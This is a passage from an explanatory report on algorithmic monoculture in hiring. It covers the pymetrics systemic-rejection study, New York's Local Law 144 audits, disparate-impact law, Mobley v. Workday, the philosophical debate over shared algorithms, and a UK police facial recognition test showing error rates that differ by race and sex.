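Bommasani and colleagues compared these rates with the independence baseline, which they calculated from the rejection rates of the positions each person had applied for. The observed rate was significantly higher for every number of applications. As a rough guide, if each application had an independent 41.8% chance of rejection, about 3% of people who applied for four positions would be rejected from all of them, as would about one in 6,000 of those who applied for ten.

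In rare cases the cause was a model shared between employers. Forty-two models served more than one employer and gave an applicant the same score at each, but few people applied to two employers that shared a model. Applicants may more often have met the same model within a single employer. The 1,746 positions used only 555 models, so someone who applied for several similar jobs at one company could have been scored by the same model each time. The rates include any such repeats because they count positions, not employers.

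People also choose how many applications to make. Most stop looking once they get a job and many keep applying if they don't, so those with many applications include many who have already been unlucky. In the extreme case where everyone stopped at their first recommendation, anyone with ten applications would already have been rejected nine times, and one more rejection would make them count as systemically rejected. The systemic rejection rate would then be far above the baseline even if every decision were independent.

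### A simulation in which everyone applies more widely

Researchers can avoid both problems because a computer model can score people for jobs they never applied for. Bommasani and colleagues drew 1,000 applicants at random and asked pymetrics to score them with 495 of its models. Because the company's systems had changed, results were available for only 939 of the applicants.

Even the applicant with the fewest recommendations was recommended by 52 models, or about 11% of them. But nobody applies for every job, so Bommasani and colleagues also simulated a more realistic search. For each applicant, they took the models that had assessed that person and added every model that shared at least one applicant with those models. This raised the average number of models per person from 1.23 to 145. They then drew models at random from each person's set and calculated how often all the drawn models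 rejected the applicant.

Systemic rejection fell below 0.1% once people applied to 25 models, but 10 would have been enough if the models had made their decisions independently. The models tended to favour and reject the same people. The applicants were a random sample and each draw consisted of different models, so neither repeated use of one model nor people's decisions about when to stop applying can explain the difference.

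The figure of 25 is an average across applicants, and those who are recommended least often need to apply to many more. If the person with 52 recommendations applied to 25 of the 495 models at random, there would be about a 6% chance that none would recommend them. Getting that chance below 0.1% would take about 60 applications. Even then, a recommendation only sends an application on to a human recruiter.

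### Rejections are not errors

The previous section compared the commercial services' outputs with correct answers, such as the digit somebody spoke. The pymetrics data has no correct answers because nobody knows whether the rejected applicants would have been good at the jobs. The excess over the baseline may therefore partly reflect real differences in suitability that any competent employer would notice.

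Modest differences between applicants would be enough to produce the observed rates. Suppose employers decide separately, with no shared software, and 12% of applicants suit few of the jobs. Each employer rejects 90% of these applicants and 35% of everyone else. The overall rejection rate would be about 42%, as in the pymetrics data. About 9% of people applying to four positions would be rejected from all of them, as would about 4% of those applying to ten. These rates are close to the 10% and 4% that Bommasani and colleagues observed.

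Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure the quality of applicants or how well the models predicted success at work. They say this affects their finding on systemic rejection but not their finding on adverse impact, because an investigation into discrimination can begin without evidence of who was better qualified. Their simulation addresses a narrower objection, that people were rejected everywhere because they applied for the wrong jobs. In the simulation, everyone did well with some of the models, but some people did well with far fewer than others.

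To show that the correlation is not just a normal feature of hiring, Bommasani and colleagues used an experiment by the economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters. Between October 2019 and April 2021, the economists sent about 83,000 applications from fictional people to 108 large US companies and recorded which led to a callback. Bommasani and colleagues grouped the résumés that shared a name and other personal details, and treated each group as one applicant.

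| Applications | Fictional applicants | No call back, expected | No call back, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,105 | 57.7% | 58.2% |
| 4 | 318 | 33.3% | 28.9% |
| 10 | 124 | 6.4% | 3.2% |
| 15 | 375 | 1.6% | 1.9% |

For every number of applications, the results were statistically indistinguishable from independent decisions. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess in their own data may therefore be distinctive to centralised screening by one vendor.

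They acknowledge that the studies differ in several ways. The experiment covered only entry-level jobs in the United States, while pymetrics screened people around the world for jobs up to director level. Companies called back about a quarter of the fictional applicants and pymetrics passed more than half of the real ones, but the baseline adjusts for this difference. Some of the 108 companies probably used screening algorithms too, but from different vendors.

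A more serious difference is that the economists designed their résumés to be equally appealing, so that only details such as the name would vary in a way that mattered. Because the candidates were equally strong, the results would look independent even if all 108 companies had agreed perfectly on what makes a good candidate. Real applicants differ in quality, so their results would be correlated under any screening method that measured something relevant to the work. A fairer comparison would follow real people who applied to many employers with unrelated screening methods.

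There is still good reason to think the shared vendor added to the correlation. If somebody with a headache plays the games badly, the same poor results go to every pymetrics client for the next 330 days. Employers with separate tests would each have tested that person again, so one bad day would have affected only one application. All the models also used contrast profiles from the same database, which may have led them to favour similar applicants. Retesting applicants after a few weeks would show how much of the correlation came from chance events on the day, and following rejected applicants into jobs elsewhere would show how much came from suitability.

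Recruiters may also overrule the software. Bommasani and colleagues don't know how employers used the recommendations, but they think a person the software didn't recommend was very likely to be rejected. They cite research in which recruiters with fewer applications to read shortlisted 18% to 31% of candidates from the bottom half of a ranking. If recruiters at pymetrics's clients had considered even one in five of the applications the software turned down, choosing independently each time, the share of people who applied ten times without anyone considering them would fall from 4% to about 0.4%. The volume of applications makes that much attention unlikely.

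### Audits under New York's Local Law 144

New York City was early to regulate this kind of software directly. Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. Employers must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. The city has enforced the law since July 2023.

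The pymetrics results show a weakness in these audits. The city's guidance describes a vendor giving an auditor data from several employers, and its sample calculation appears to merge that data before calculating impact ratios. An auditor who did this with pymetrics's records would report a ratio of 0.90 for Black applicants and miss all 82 positions. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors and regulators calculate the ratio for each position instead. This would be harder for small employers, since 20 applicants for a position are too few to calculate a meaningful ratio.

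Enforcement has also been weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations where the city had found one (RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026)). The city's department promised to adopt most of the audit's recommendations (Timko and Schmidt, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). Better enforcement will not reveal gaps between positions if the bias audits continue to pool their data.

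### The federal retreat from disparate impact

The four-fifths rule belongs to the law on *disparate impact*, under which a practice can be unlawful because of its unequal effects, even if the employer intended no discrimination. An employer with a low ratio can still defend the practice as related to the job and necessary for the business, and the person suing can reply that a less discriminatory alternative would have worked equally well. Bommasani and colleagues could not tell whether pymetrics could have built such an alternative.

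The federal government is now abandoning this approach. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the EEOC's interpretation of the law, including the 1978 guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule, is unconstitutional. The Justice Department argues that the guidelines pressured employers to discriminate by race to avoid unequal results. The EEOC planned to rescind its interpretive parts of the guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, according to the National Law Review.

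The opinion would also make cases harder to prove. Workers would have to show that a specific policy caused a specific disparity and that an equally effective alternative exists (JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026)). Figures like those from pymetrics could help workers prove the disparity, since they isolate one step in the hiring process, but they don't show whether an alternative exists.

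Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, defends the older approach in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026). She argues that the law's basic test for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires, and that this test remains one of the few ways to hold anyone accountable until Congress passes new laws. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out that the Justice Department's opinion does not change the statute or end claims by private individuals or under state law. Some states are adding protections. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions and has prohibited its discriminatory use (Cunningham and Witt, 2026).

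Federal agencies will also have less data. Bommasani and colleagues had pointed to the annual reports in which companies with at least 100 employees tell the EEOC the race and sex of their workforce. These reports gave investigators a starting point, though they couldn't reveal systemic rejection because they don't follow individuals from one employer to another. In July, the EEOC (2026) proposed abolishing them, and in December it voted 2–1 to end the collection after six decades, according to *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (Hsu, 2026).

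### Mobley v. Workday

Private lawsuits matter more now that the EEOC is withdrawing. In the most prominent, *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley sued Workday in California in 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software. Workday replied that it was not the applicants' employer. The court let the claims proceed on the theory that a vendor can be liable as an agent of the employers it serves (Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools*).

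In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join a collective action on age discrimination. She reasoned that the question of whether Workday's system had a disparate impact on them had one answer for the whole group (Mealey's, *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit*). Workday later argued that the federal age-discrimination law does not protect job applicants from disparate impact (HR Dive). The judge refused to dismiss the claims (Sellers, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, June 2026).

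More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up that group and to refuse wider classes that could include millions of applicants. Workday says a court could judge the effects of the three disputed features only job by job, because two companies built them using different data and each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them.

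The pymetrics study found large differences between positions that its pooled figures didn't show, which gives some support to Workday's argument that one answer cannot cover every employer. But the simulation found that one vendor's models tended to reject the same people even though each model was trained for a different role, so separate configurations don't prove that the results are unrelated. The comparison is limited because pymetrics scored games, while Workday's tools compare applications with job postings.

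Workday also says there is no evidence that its features ever scored most of the people who joined. It notes that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features made no difference, because most applications fail everywhere and only a comparison of rejection rates would show an effect. The plaintiffs cannot easily compare rates by age because, according to Workday, the data their expert received contains no ages. Workday also says the expert gave no opinion on what caused the rejections. Judge Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

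## The dispute over whether shared algorithms shut people out

US law can help a rejected applicant if a vendor's software discriminates by age or race. It offers much less to someone the software rejects everywhere they apply for an unrelated reason. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether that person has a moral complaint, and about whether shared algorithms put more people in that position. The answers affect what an assessor should measure.

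### Arbitrary rejection at scale

The best-known objection to monoculture comes from *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (Creel and Hellman, 2022). Creel and Hellman concede that a single rejection doesn't wrong anyone just by being arbitrary. A decision is arbitrary, in their sense, if it doesn't serve the decision-maker's own aims, such as interviewing only people with purple shoelaces. An applicant who objects to this is asking the employer to pursue its own interests more competently, and Creel and Hellman doubt that employers owe applicants that. An employer can still wrong people by discriminating or by breaking a promise about how it will choose, but then the discrimination or the broken promise is what makes the decision wrong, not its arbitrariness.

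Machine learning easily produces arbitrary rules because a model can pick up accidental patterns in its training data. If the few Williams College graduates in the data happened to be poor employees, the model may reject every later applicant from Williams. A Williams graduate can apply elsewhere if only one employer uses this model, but if most employers use it, she loses access to most jobs in her field. Creel and Hellman think this would be objectionable under many moral theories. The harm depends on how many employers share the model and how much the opportunity matters. A sensible rule could also shut her out completely, but an arbitrary rule has no benefit to offset the harm.

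Creel and Hellman want the law to stop one company's algorithms from dominating a sector. They don't expect competition to be enough, since rival companies often train their algorithms on the same data. For instance, developers of medical deep-learning systems in the United States have disproportionately used data from patients in three states.

Their main remedy is randomisation. Suppose ten of 1,000 applicants are well qualified. One model finds nine of them but misses Juan, and another finds nine but misses Alice. Both models classify 999 people correctly, so an employer has no reason to prefer either. If every employer uses the first model, Juan never reaches a shortlist. If each employer tosses a coin to choose between the two, Juan and Alice each make about half of the shortlists, and the chance that five employers all miss Juan is 1 in 32. Each employer still makes one error, but the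 errors no longer all fall on the same person. The coin toss has to be separate for each application, because a vendor that drew a model once per applicant and reused the result would still shut some people out completely.

Creel develops the argument in an unpublished manuscript, which *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) describes and disputes. She relies on the philosopher Thomas Scanlon's contractualism, which holds that an arrangement is wrong if someone it affects could reasonably reject it. She argues that people whom every employer's software screens out could reasonably reject a monoculture, provided that a cheap and workable alternative would reduce such exclusion rather than move it to other people. She thinks randomisation by individual firms is such an alternative. The abstract of her talk in MIT LIDS's *AI4Society Seminar* (2025) adds that human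 mistakes are "typically heterogenous", while a person assessed again by the same model may suffer the same mistake.

### Bottlenecks to opportunity

A related objection applies even to algorithms that make no mistakes. In *Algorithmic Pluralism*, Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2023) borrow the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin's idea of a *bottleneck*, a narrow place through which people must pass to reach many opportunities. They describe a society that reserves its best food, housing and pay for warriors, whom it chooses by a contest at age sixteen. Even if every child had the same training and the contest measured fighting ability perfectly, a child gifted at music or mathematics would have no way to succeed.

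A bottleneck is *severe* if it affects many people and opportunities and is hard to get around. It is *legitimate* if its criteria are well justified. Jain and colleagues hold that a severe bottleneck calls for action even when it is legitimate.

They don't insist on many algorithms. They imagine a rich society in which a single algorithm gives good lives to 99% of people and leaves out a different 1% each year, which they consider acceptable because people keep getting new chances. They would object to ten different algorithms that always favoured the same small group. An assessor who shares this view should follow what happens to individuals over several years, since the number of vendors in a market is a poor measure of whether the same people keep being left out.

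### How a more accurate algorithm can lead to worse hires

Monoculture can also hurt employers. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, studied two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluator or an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The human evaluators are equally accurate and make independent errors, and the algorithm is more accurate than either. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

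Suppose that one candidate is outstanding and the rest are equally ordinary. A human evaluator spots the outstanding candidate 60% of the time, and the algorithm spots her 80% of the time. Each ranks her first after spotting her and last after missing her. The table shows a firm's chance of hiring her in this invented case.

| The firm uses | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
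|---|---|---|
| Its own evaluator | 42% | 36% |
| The algorithm | 56% | 40% |

When both firms use the algorithm, the one that hires first gets her 80% of the time. The other never does, because if the algorithm missed her for the first firm, it also missed her for the second. Each firm's chance is therefore 40%. A firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does. But if both use it, the chance that either firm hires her is 80%, compared with 84% if both keep their own evaluators.

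Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, however accurate the human evaluators are, some more accurate algorithm will have this effect, provided that two conditions hold. Take two independent rankings of equal accuracy, *π* and *σ*, and write *π*₁ and *π*₂ for the values of the candidates whom *π* places first and second. One condition is that

E[*π*₁ − *π*₂ | *π* and *σ* disagree about first place] > 0.

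One condition is that the candidate ranked first is better on average than the candidate ranked second, even when an equally accurate ranking puts someone else first. If this holds, a committee with two posts to fill should hire its first choice and rank the remaining candidates afresh the next day, instead of hiring the original runner-up. The other condition is that a firm hiring second does better if its rival used a less accurate ranking, because good candidates are then more likely to be left.

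The theorem proves that the loss is possible but gives little indication of how common or large it is. In the example above, it occurs only if the algorithm's success rate is between 75% and 84%. Below 75%, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm would keep its own evaluator, and above 84%, sharing the algorithm is better than using two human evaluators. The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's own examples are small. In one with three candidates, the loss is about 4%, and in another with three firms, average quality is 0.551 instead of 0.552. They also found that sharing makes no difference in one standard model of ranking errors, and that in another, with 15 candidates, a firm can do better by using the same ranking as its rival.

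Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) show in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that if each firm chooses its source of advice in its own interest, the total value of the people hired is at least half of what the best choice of sources would achieve. In the example, the best choice is for one firm to use the algorithm and the other its own evaluator, which gives a 92% chance that somebody hires the outstanding candidate. The equilibrium gives an 80% chance, well above half of that.

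They call this result reassuring, although half the value is a lot to lose. The limit also assumes that no hire does more harm than good, and that each source is more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. An algorithm that consistently ranks strong candidates from one group below weaker candidates from another violates the second assumption, and the guarantee weakens as the bias grows. An assessor would need to check for such a bias before relying on the guarantee.

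### The same number of people without jobs

Raghavan has since joined the philosopher Brian Hedden in defending monoculture against most of its critics. They consider an extreme case in which algorithms do all the hiring, because if this is fairly harmless, milder forms probably are too. Their main reply is that if 100 people compete for 90 jobs and firms fill every job, ten people go without, however many algorithms the firms use. An applicant rejected by one firm can also be hired by another that uses the same ranking. If the first firm has only one job, it rejects its runner-up, who then becomes the next firm's first choice.

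The smallest example has three candidates, A, B and C, and two firms with one job each. There are six ways to rank three candidates. If the firms share an algorithm, C gets no job in the two rankings that put C last. If they use separate algorithms, there are 36 pairs of rankings. C gets no job in the six pairs where the first firm hires A and the second ranks B above C, and in the six where the first firm hires B and the second ranks A above C. C's chance of getting no job is therefore one third in both cases, 2 in 6 with a shared algorithm and 12 in 36 with separate ones.

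This follows because one of the three candidates always misses out and the example treats all rankings as equally likely. Rankings that contain some information about the candidates' quality change who misses out. Suppose A is the best candidate, C is the worst, and each pair that a ranking puts in the wrong order halves the probability of that ranking.

| Chance of missing out | One shared ranking | Two independent rankings |
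|---|---|---|
| A (best) | 14.3% | 11.6% |
| B | 28.6% | 28.6% |
| C (worst) | 57.1% | 59.9% |

In a large market the difference can be much bigger. Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, model many firms that estimate each applicant's ability with random error. Each firm makes offers to applicants who score above a cutoff, and applicants take the offer they like best. The cutoff settles at the level that just fills the jobs. If the firms use separate estimates, an applicant needs only one score above the cutoff to get an offer. As the number of firms grows, an applicant's best score becomes a reliable guide to ability, so the firms together hire almost exactly the strongest people, even though each firm's estimates are poor. If the firms share one estimate, a single bad score can leave a strong applicant without any offer.

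This advantage of separate estimates depends on large errors being rare. If firms fairly often overestimate applicants by a wide margin, an applicant's highest score is mostly luck. Hedden and Raghavan report a later proof by Peng and Garg that, in such a market, everyone ends up with the same chance of a job as the number of firms grows, regardless of ability.

Some applicants also gain from a shared score. Anyone above the cutoff gets an offer from every firm and can take their favourite job, while separate scores leave many people with a job they like less. A strong applicant may therefore have to weigh a better chance of their favourite job under a shared score against a better chance of any job under separate scores. Separate scores also favour people who send more applications, because each one is another chance of a lucky score. Peng and Garg cite US college admissions, where students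 who sent 15 or more applications through the Common App were 2.5 times as likely to have attended a private high school.

If the number of jobs is fixed, an assessor can't tell from the share of people who get no job whether a shared algorithm did harm. The assessor learns more by asking whether some of those people were better candidates than some of the people hired. That comparison assumes all employers want the same thing, as Peng and Garg do in their model. They expect a shared algorithm to do worse where employers' needs differ, since it would give less weight to strengths that only some employers value. This concern is close to the objection about bottlenecks, and pointing out that the number of jobs is fixed does not answer it.

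### When a whole group misses out

Hedden and Raghavan point out that people can be left without a job even if no algorithm ranks them low. If 90 firms with one job each all rank the same person second, and each has a different first choice, that person gets no job. So a minority may not be safer with 90 algorithms than with one, even though 90 algorithms are less likely to share an extreme bias.

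Which arrangement is riskier depends on the algorithms. The table shows the chance that one group gets neither job when there are two jobs and four candidates, two from each of two groups.

| The algorithms available | One shared algorithm | Two separate algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Each puts one group last, equally often either group | 100% | 50% |
| Each ranks the candidates at random | 33% | 33% |
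| Each puts one person from each group in its top two | 0% | 25% |

When every algorithm has an extreme bias, a shared one always gives both jobs to the same group, while two separate ones do so only if their biases match. When every algorithm is balanced, a shared one always picks one person from each group, but separate ones may pick two people from the same group. In all three rows each group gets one job on average, and sharing changes only how much the result varies around that average, as with the stalled taxis.

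Hedden and Raghavan say that none of these assumptions is obviously more realistic than the others. But an assessor can test a particular product by running its algorithm on a varied set of applicants and checking whether it ranks any group near the bottom. If it does, having several vendors will help only if their biases differ. Vendors whose algorithms were all trained on the same history of biased hiring would tend to rank the same group last. An auditor can trace a bad outcome to a single algorithm's ranking, but this is much harder when the outcome depends on ninety rankings and the order in which the firms hired.

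### Decisions without a fixed number of places

Hedden and Raghavan accept that if firms hired everyone above a fixed score, separate algorithms would leave fewer people jobless. They reply that this scenario assumes a world with more jobs. This is a fair reply about hiring, but many other decisions do use a threshold. Diagnosing one patient correctly doesn't prevent another from being diagnosed correctly, and a welfare office may have to pay everyone who qualifies.

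Suppose three lenders each turn down 20% of the people who would repay a loan. If they share an algorithm, 20% of these borrowers can't get a loan from any of them, compared with 0.8% if the lenders' errors are independent. But independent errors also let more people who would default get a loan. If each lender approves 20% of them, 49% can borrow from at least one lender, compared with 20% under a shared algorithm. An assessor of threshold decisions can treat the rate of systemic failure as a direct measure of harm, but should report the wrong approvals alongside it.

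Hedden and Raghavan put lending in the same class as hiring, because lenders have roughly a fixed amount of money to lend. That is true of a lender that has already lent all it can, but less so of one that would lend more if it trusted more applicants. Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine and criminal justice to later work. Someone denied public benefits may have no second office to try, only an appeal, which won't help much if the official who hears it relies on the same software.

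The number of applicants who pass job screening isn't fixed either. Bommasani and colleagues defined systemic failure in hiring as getting no interviews from any company. Suppose ten firms have one job each, and each interviews ten of the same 100 applicants. If the firms share an algorithm, the same ten people get all 100 interviews and the other 90 get none. If the firms use independent algorithms, about 65 people get at least one interview. Ten people get jobs either way, so the difference matters only if being considered has value in itself.

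### The value of a chance

Creel thinks an applicant has a chance at a job only if a person will consider the application. Hedden and Raghavan compare this to saying that a team that misses the playoffs had no chance of the title when the season began. They accept that an interview can give someone practice or confidence, but think getting past the software is often worth little to people who don't get the job, especially if they never learn that they got past it.

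Creel's argument works only if an alternative reduces exclusion instead of shifting it to other people. With a fixed number of jobs, randomisation only changes who goes without one. It does reduce the number of people whom no recruiter ever considers, so her argument depends heavily on how much being considered is worth. It is probably worth most where recruiters can recognise strengths that the software misses. An assessor can avoid taking sides by reporting both how many people got no job and how many never reached a recruiter. The pymetrics records concern only the second figure.

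Chances might also matter for fairness. The philosopher John Broome argues that people with equal claims to something indivisible should have equal chances of getting it, and that people with unequal claims should have chances in proportion to their claims. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning*, apply this view to algorithms that allocate scarce goods, and find that many ways of randomising reduce accuracy only slightly.

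Hedden and Raghavan reply that fairness may require only giving a job to the best-qualified person. They add that even if Broome is right, a lottery can be less fair than no lottery. If, based on their claims, two people should have chances of 90% and 10%, giving the first person the job outright is closer to the ideal than tossing a coin.

This is a good objection to careless lotteries, but it doesn't apply to Juan and Alice. They are equally qualified, and which of them gets shortlisted depends on an accidental choice between two equally accurate models. To find such cases, an assessor could train several models of about the same accuracy and count the applicants on whom they disagree. The employer could then randomise among those models with almost no loss of accuracy.

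The same people might still miss out year after year. Hedden and Raghavan answer that any decent algorithm will respond to new qualifications and experience, and that separate algorithms can also keep rejecting the same person. Suppose two firms, each with one job, rank three candidates A, B, C and C, B, A. B gets no job, and still gets none if both firms reverse their rankings the next year. However, these points do not help someone whose shared score is wrong and slow to change, as a pymetrics applicant's could be for 330 days. The assessor would have to track individuals to see how long such errors last, because the unemployment rate could be the same every year whether or not the same people were out of work.

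### Pooling judgements in one algorithm

Hedden and Raghavan take the argument from information more seriously. Several independent evaluators have more information between them than one does, which is why separate estimates work so well in Peng and Garg's market. The advantage shrinks if the evaluators make the same mistakes. Hiring managers, for example, tend to overrate attractive people and underrate those with foreign accents. The commercial services and language models discussed earlier also shared many errors.

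A single algorithm could also combine the separate judgements. In the invented example with one outstanding candidate, there are three sources of judgement, two human evaluators and an algorithm, and at least one of them identifies her 96.8% of the time. A shared ranking that drew on all three would therefore beat the best way of dividing them between the firms. Pooling is unusually easy in this example because ordinary candidates are never mistaken for outstanding ones. Hedden and Raghavan compared three arrangements in simulated markets with 1,000 candidates. A shared algorithm that averaged all the firms' estimates chose the best candidates, separate algorithms did almost as well, and a shared algorithm with only one estimate did worst. Averaging can also discourage applicants from gaming one test, since a better score on it raises the average only a little.

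In practice, somebody still has to produce the separate judgements, and firms that dismiss their evaluators once they have the shared algorithm will have none to pool. Hedden and Raghavan admit that collecting every hiring manager's opinion might defeat the purpose of building an algorithm. They expect competition to help, because a firm that looks for new information can hire good people its rivals' shared algorithm overlooks.

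Engineers use "ensemble" both for averaging models and for choosing randomly among them, but the two methods solve different problems. An average usually makes fewer errors, but every employer sees the same result, so anyone it misjudges is misjudged by all of them. Random choice doesn't make the models more accurate, but it spreads their errors among more people. A vendor that offers an "ensemble" as protection against systemic rejection should have to specify which method it means.

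### Learning about people the algorithm rejects

Perhaps the most compelling objection, according to Hedden and Raghavan, is that a shared algorithm may stop learning. If the first few recruiters happen to scroll past someone's profile, a hiring platform may stop showing it, so nobody finds out whether that person was a good candidate.

Hedden and Raghavan model this with two options whose success rates nobody knows. People arrive one at a time and choose the option with the better record so far. If the better option happens to do badly early on, everyone may abandon it permanently. Suppose that, from given starting data, this happens 20% of the time when everyone shares one record. If three groups start from the same data but keep separate records, all three abandon the better option only 0.8% of the time. The rest of the time, at least one group keeps using it and producing evidence of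 how good it is. They prove that, over a long enough period, even an observer who sees all the data is more likely to be wrong about which option is better if everyone shares one record than if groups keep separate ones.

Firms have to experiment somewhat when hiring, because they can't all employ the same favourite candidate. Separate algorithms still outperformed an ordinary shared one in a simulation with 100 candidates and 200 rounds of hiring. When the shared algorithm started with every firm's information, firms hired better people than they did with separate algorithms, and gathered about as much evidence on who the best candidates were. The simulation assumes that each firm can see how well its rivals' employees perform, which real firms rarely disclose.

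Designers of a shared algorithm can also build in experimentation by raising the scores of people about whom it has little information. Hedden and Raghavan cite a study of a Fortune 500 company in which this method selected a more demographically diverse group than ranking people by estimated quality alone. An employer may not want to take part, since it takes the risk of trying a candidate whose ability is uncertain, while later employers also benefit from what it learns. An assessor could therefore make a small amount of experimentation a condition of using the software. If pymetrics had sent recruiters a random 1% of the applications it turned down, they would have received about 17,500 over the four years. Tracking the people hired this way would have given the first direct estimate of how often the software rejected someone who could do the work.

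## Police facial recognition with different error rates by race and sex

Every UK police force can use the same face-matching software to search the same collection of about 19 million custody photographs, so a flaw in the software affects policing across the country. The photographs are in the Police National Database, which the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, provides to the police. On 4 December 2025 the Home Office published a test in which the software wrongly picked out Black and Asian people far more often than White people. Police chiefs had known about the problem for more than a year.

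### How a search returns candidates

An officer starts with a *probe image*, such as a CCTV still of an unknown suspect. The software compares it with the photographs in the database, gives each pair a similarity score and lists the best matches as *candidates*. A *threshold* sets the minimum score for a photograph to be listed. Without one, every search returns somebody, even if the suspect has never been arrested. A trained operator then compares the faces by eye and passes any apparent match to an investigating officer. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test, police treat a match as intelligence rather than evidence and must look for corroboration before acting on it.

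A search can go wrong in two ways, and each has its own rate:

False positive identification rate = searches that return a wrong person ÷ all searches for people who are not in the database

False negative identification rate = searches that miss the right person ÷ all searches for people who are in the database

When the software returns a false positive, the person in the returned custody photograph may become a suspect in a crime they had nothing to do with. The person in the probe image is not harmed. Many people in the custody photograph collection have no conviction, and Wilding and Milmo reported in *Hundreds of thousands of innocent people on police databases* that large numbers were never charged.

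### The test and its results

The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, ran the test for the Home Office. Its report, *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), covers version 5.5 of Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan, the version police use. The photographs came from a set the laboratory had already used to test another company's software (National Physical Laboratory, 2023). They show 401 volunteers, most from acting and extras agencies and the rest police cadets under 18. Each volunteer posed for custody-style and smartphone pictures, and nearly all took selfies.

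The researchers placed one picture of each volunteer among about 180,000 real custody photographs, roughly 30,000 from each of six groups: Asian, Black and White women and men. They ran 3,513 searches with the volunteer's own picture in the database and 3,914 without it. With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in all but three of the 3,513 searches. With a threshold, the results depended heavily on its value.

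| Threshold | Right person missed | Wrong person returned |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.2% | 32.6% |
| 0.75 | 0.5% | 13.1% |
| 0.80 | 1.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.85 | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| 0.90 | 8.1% | 0.0% |

The laboratory compared false positives between groups at 0.80 and missed matches at 0.90. The standard error in the next table shows how much the false positive rate would typically vary if the laboratory repeated the test with different volunteers.

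| Group | Volunteers | Wrong person returned (0.80) | Standard error | Right person missed (0.90) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 53 | 3.0% | 0.9 | 3.1% |
| Asian men | 45 | 5.3% | 2.2 | 1.0% |
| Black women | 60 | 9.9% | 2.6 | 9.9% |
| Black men | 51 | 0.4% | 0.3 | 17.0% |
| White women | 82 | 0.1% | 0.1 | 7.9% |
| White men | 86 | 0.0% | 0.0 | 9.5% |

The Home Office said the software was more likely to wrongly return people from some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". It has not disclosed the threshold that police use, but it said that at this setting the software found the right person in over 99% of the test searches where that was possible. In the laboratory's results, the software achieved this at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower, but not at 0.85. The police threshold was therefore probably in the range where the gaps between groups are large. At 0.75, for instance,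 the false positive rate was 38.5% for Black women and 3.2% for White women.

### Splitting the results into groups

*Disaggregated testing* means calculating error rates for each group separately, and the results depend on which groups the tester picks. The laboratory chose three broad ethnic groups because they are the largest in the population and in arrest records. The 24 volunteers of mixed or other ethnicity had no separate error rate.

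Error rates by race or sex alone can hide differences that appear when the two are combined. The false positive rate at 0.80 was 3.8% for women, 1.5% for men and 5.5% for Black people. Nearly all the errors in the Black group involved women, but these figures alone could suggest that Black men also face a high risk. Among Asian volunteers, men had the higher rate, though that difference could easily be due to chance.

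The rate also varied with age: it was 0.1% for volunteers aged 42 and over and between 2% and 5% for younger ones. But splitting the volunteers by race, sex and the laboratory's four age bands at once would make 24 groups averaging 16 people each, too few to measure a small error rate.

A useful guide here is the *rule of three*. If a test of *n* independent trials produces no errors, the highest true rate still reasonably compatible with that result satisfies

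(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

A system that makes no errors in 300 trials could still have a true error rate of about 1%. White men had no false positives at 0.80 in roughly 840 searches, which would put the upper limit on their false positive rate at about 0.4%. But those searches used pictures of only 86 men, and several pictures of one man tend to succeed or fail together. If we count men instead of searches, the test can't rule out that about 3.5% of White men would get a false positive. For a group of 16 people with no errors, the upper limit is nearly one in five.

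Repeated pictures also make the figure for Black women less certain than it looks. About 590 independent searches would give a standard error of 1.2 percentage points, but the laboratory reports 2.6, which is what about 130 independent searches would give. The true rate could plausibly be from 5% to 15%, still far above the rate for White women.

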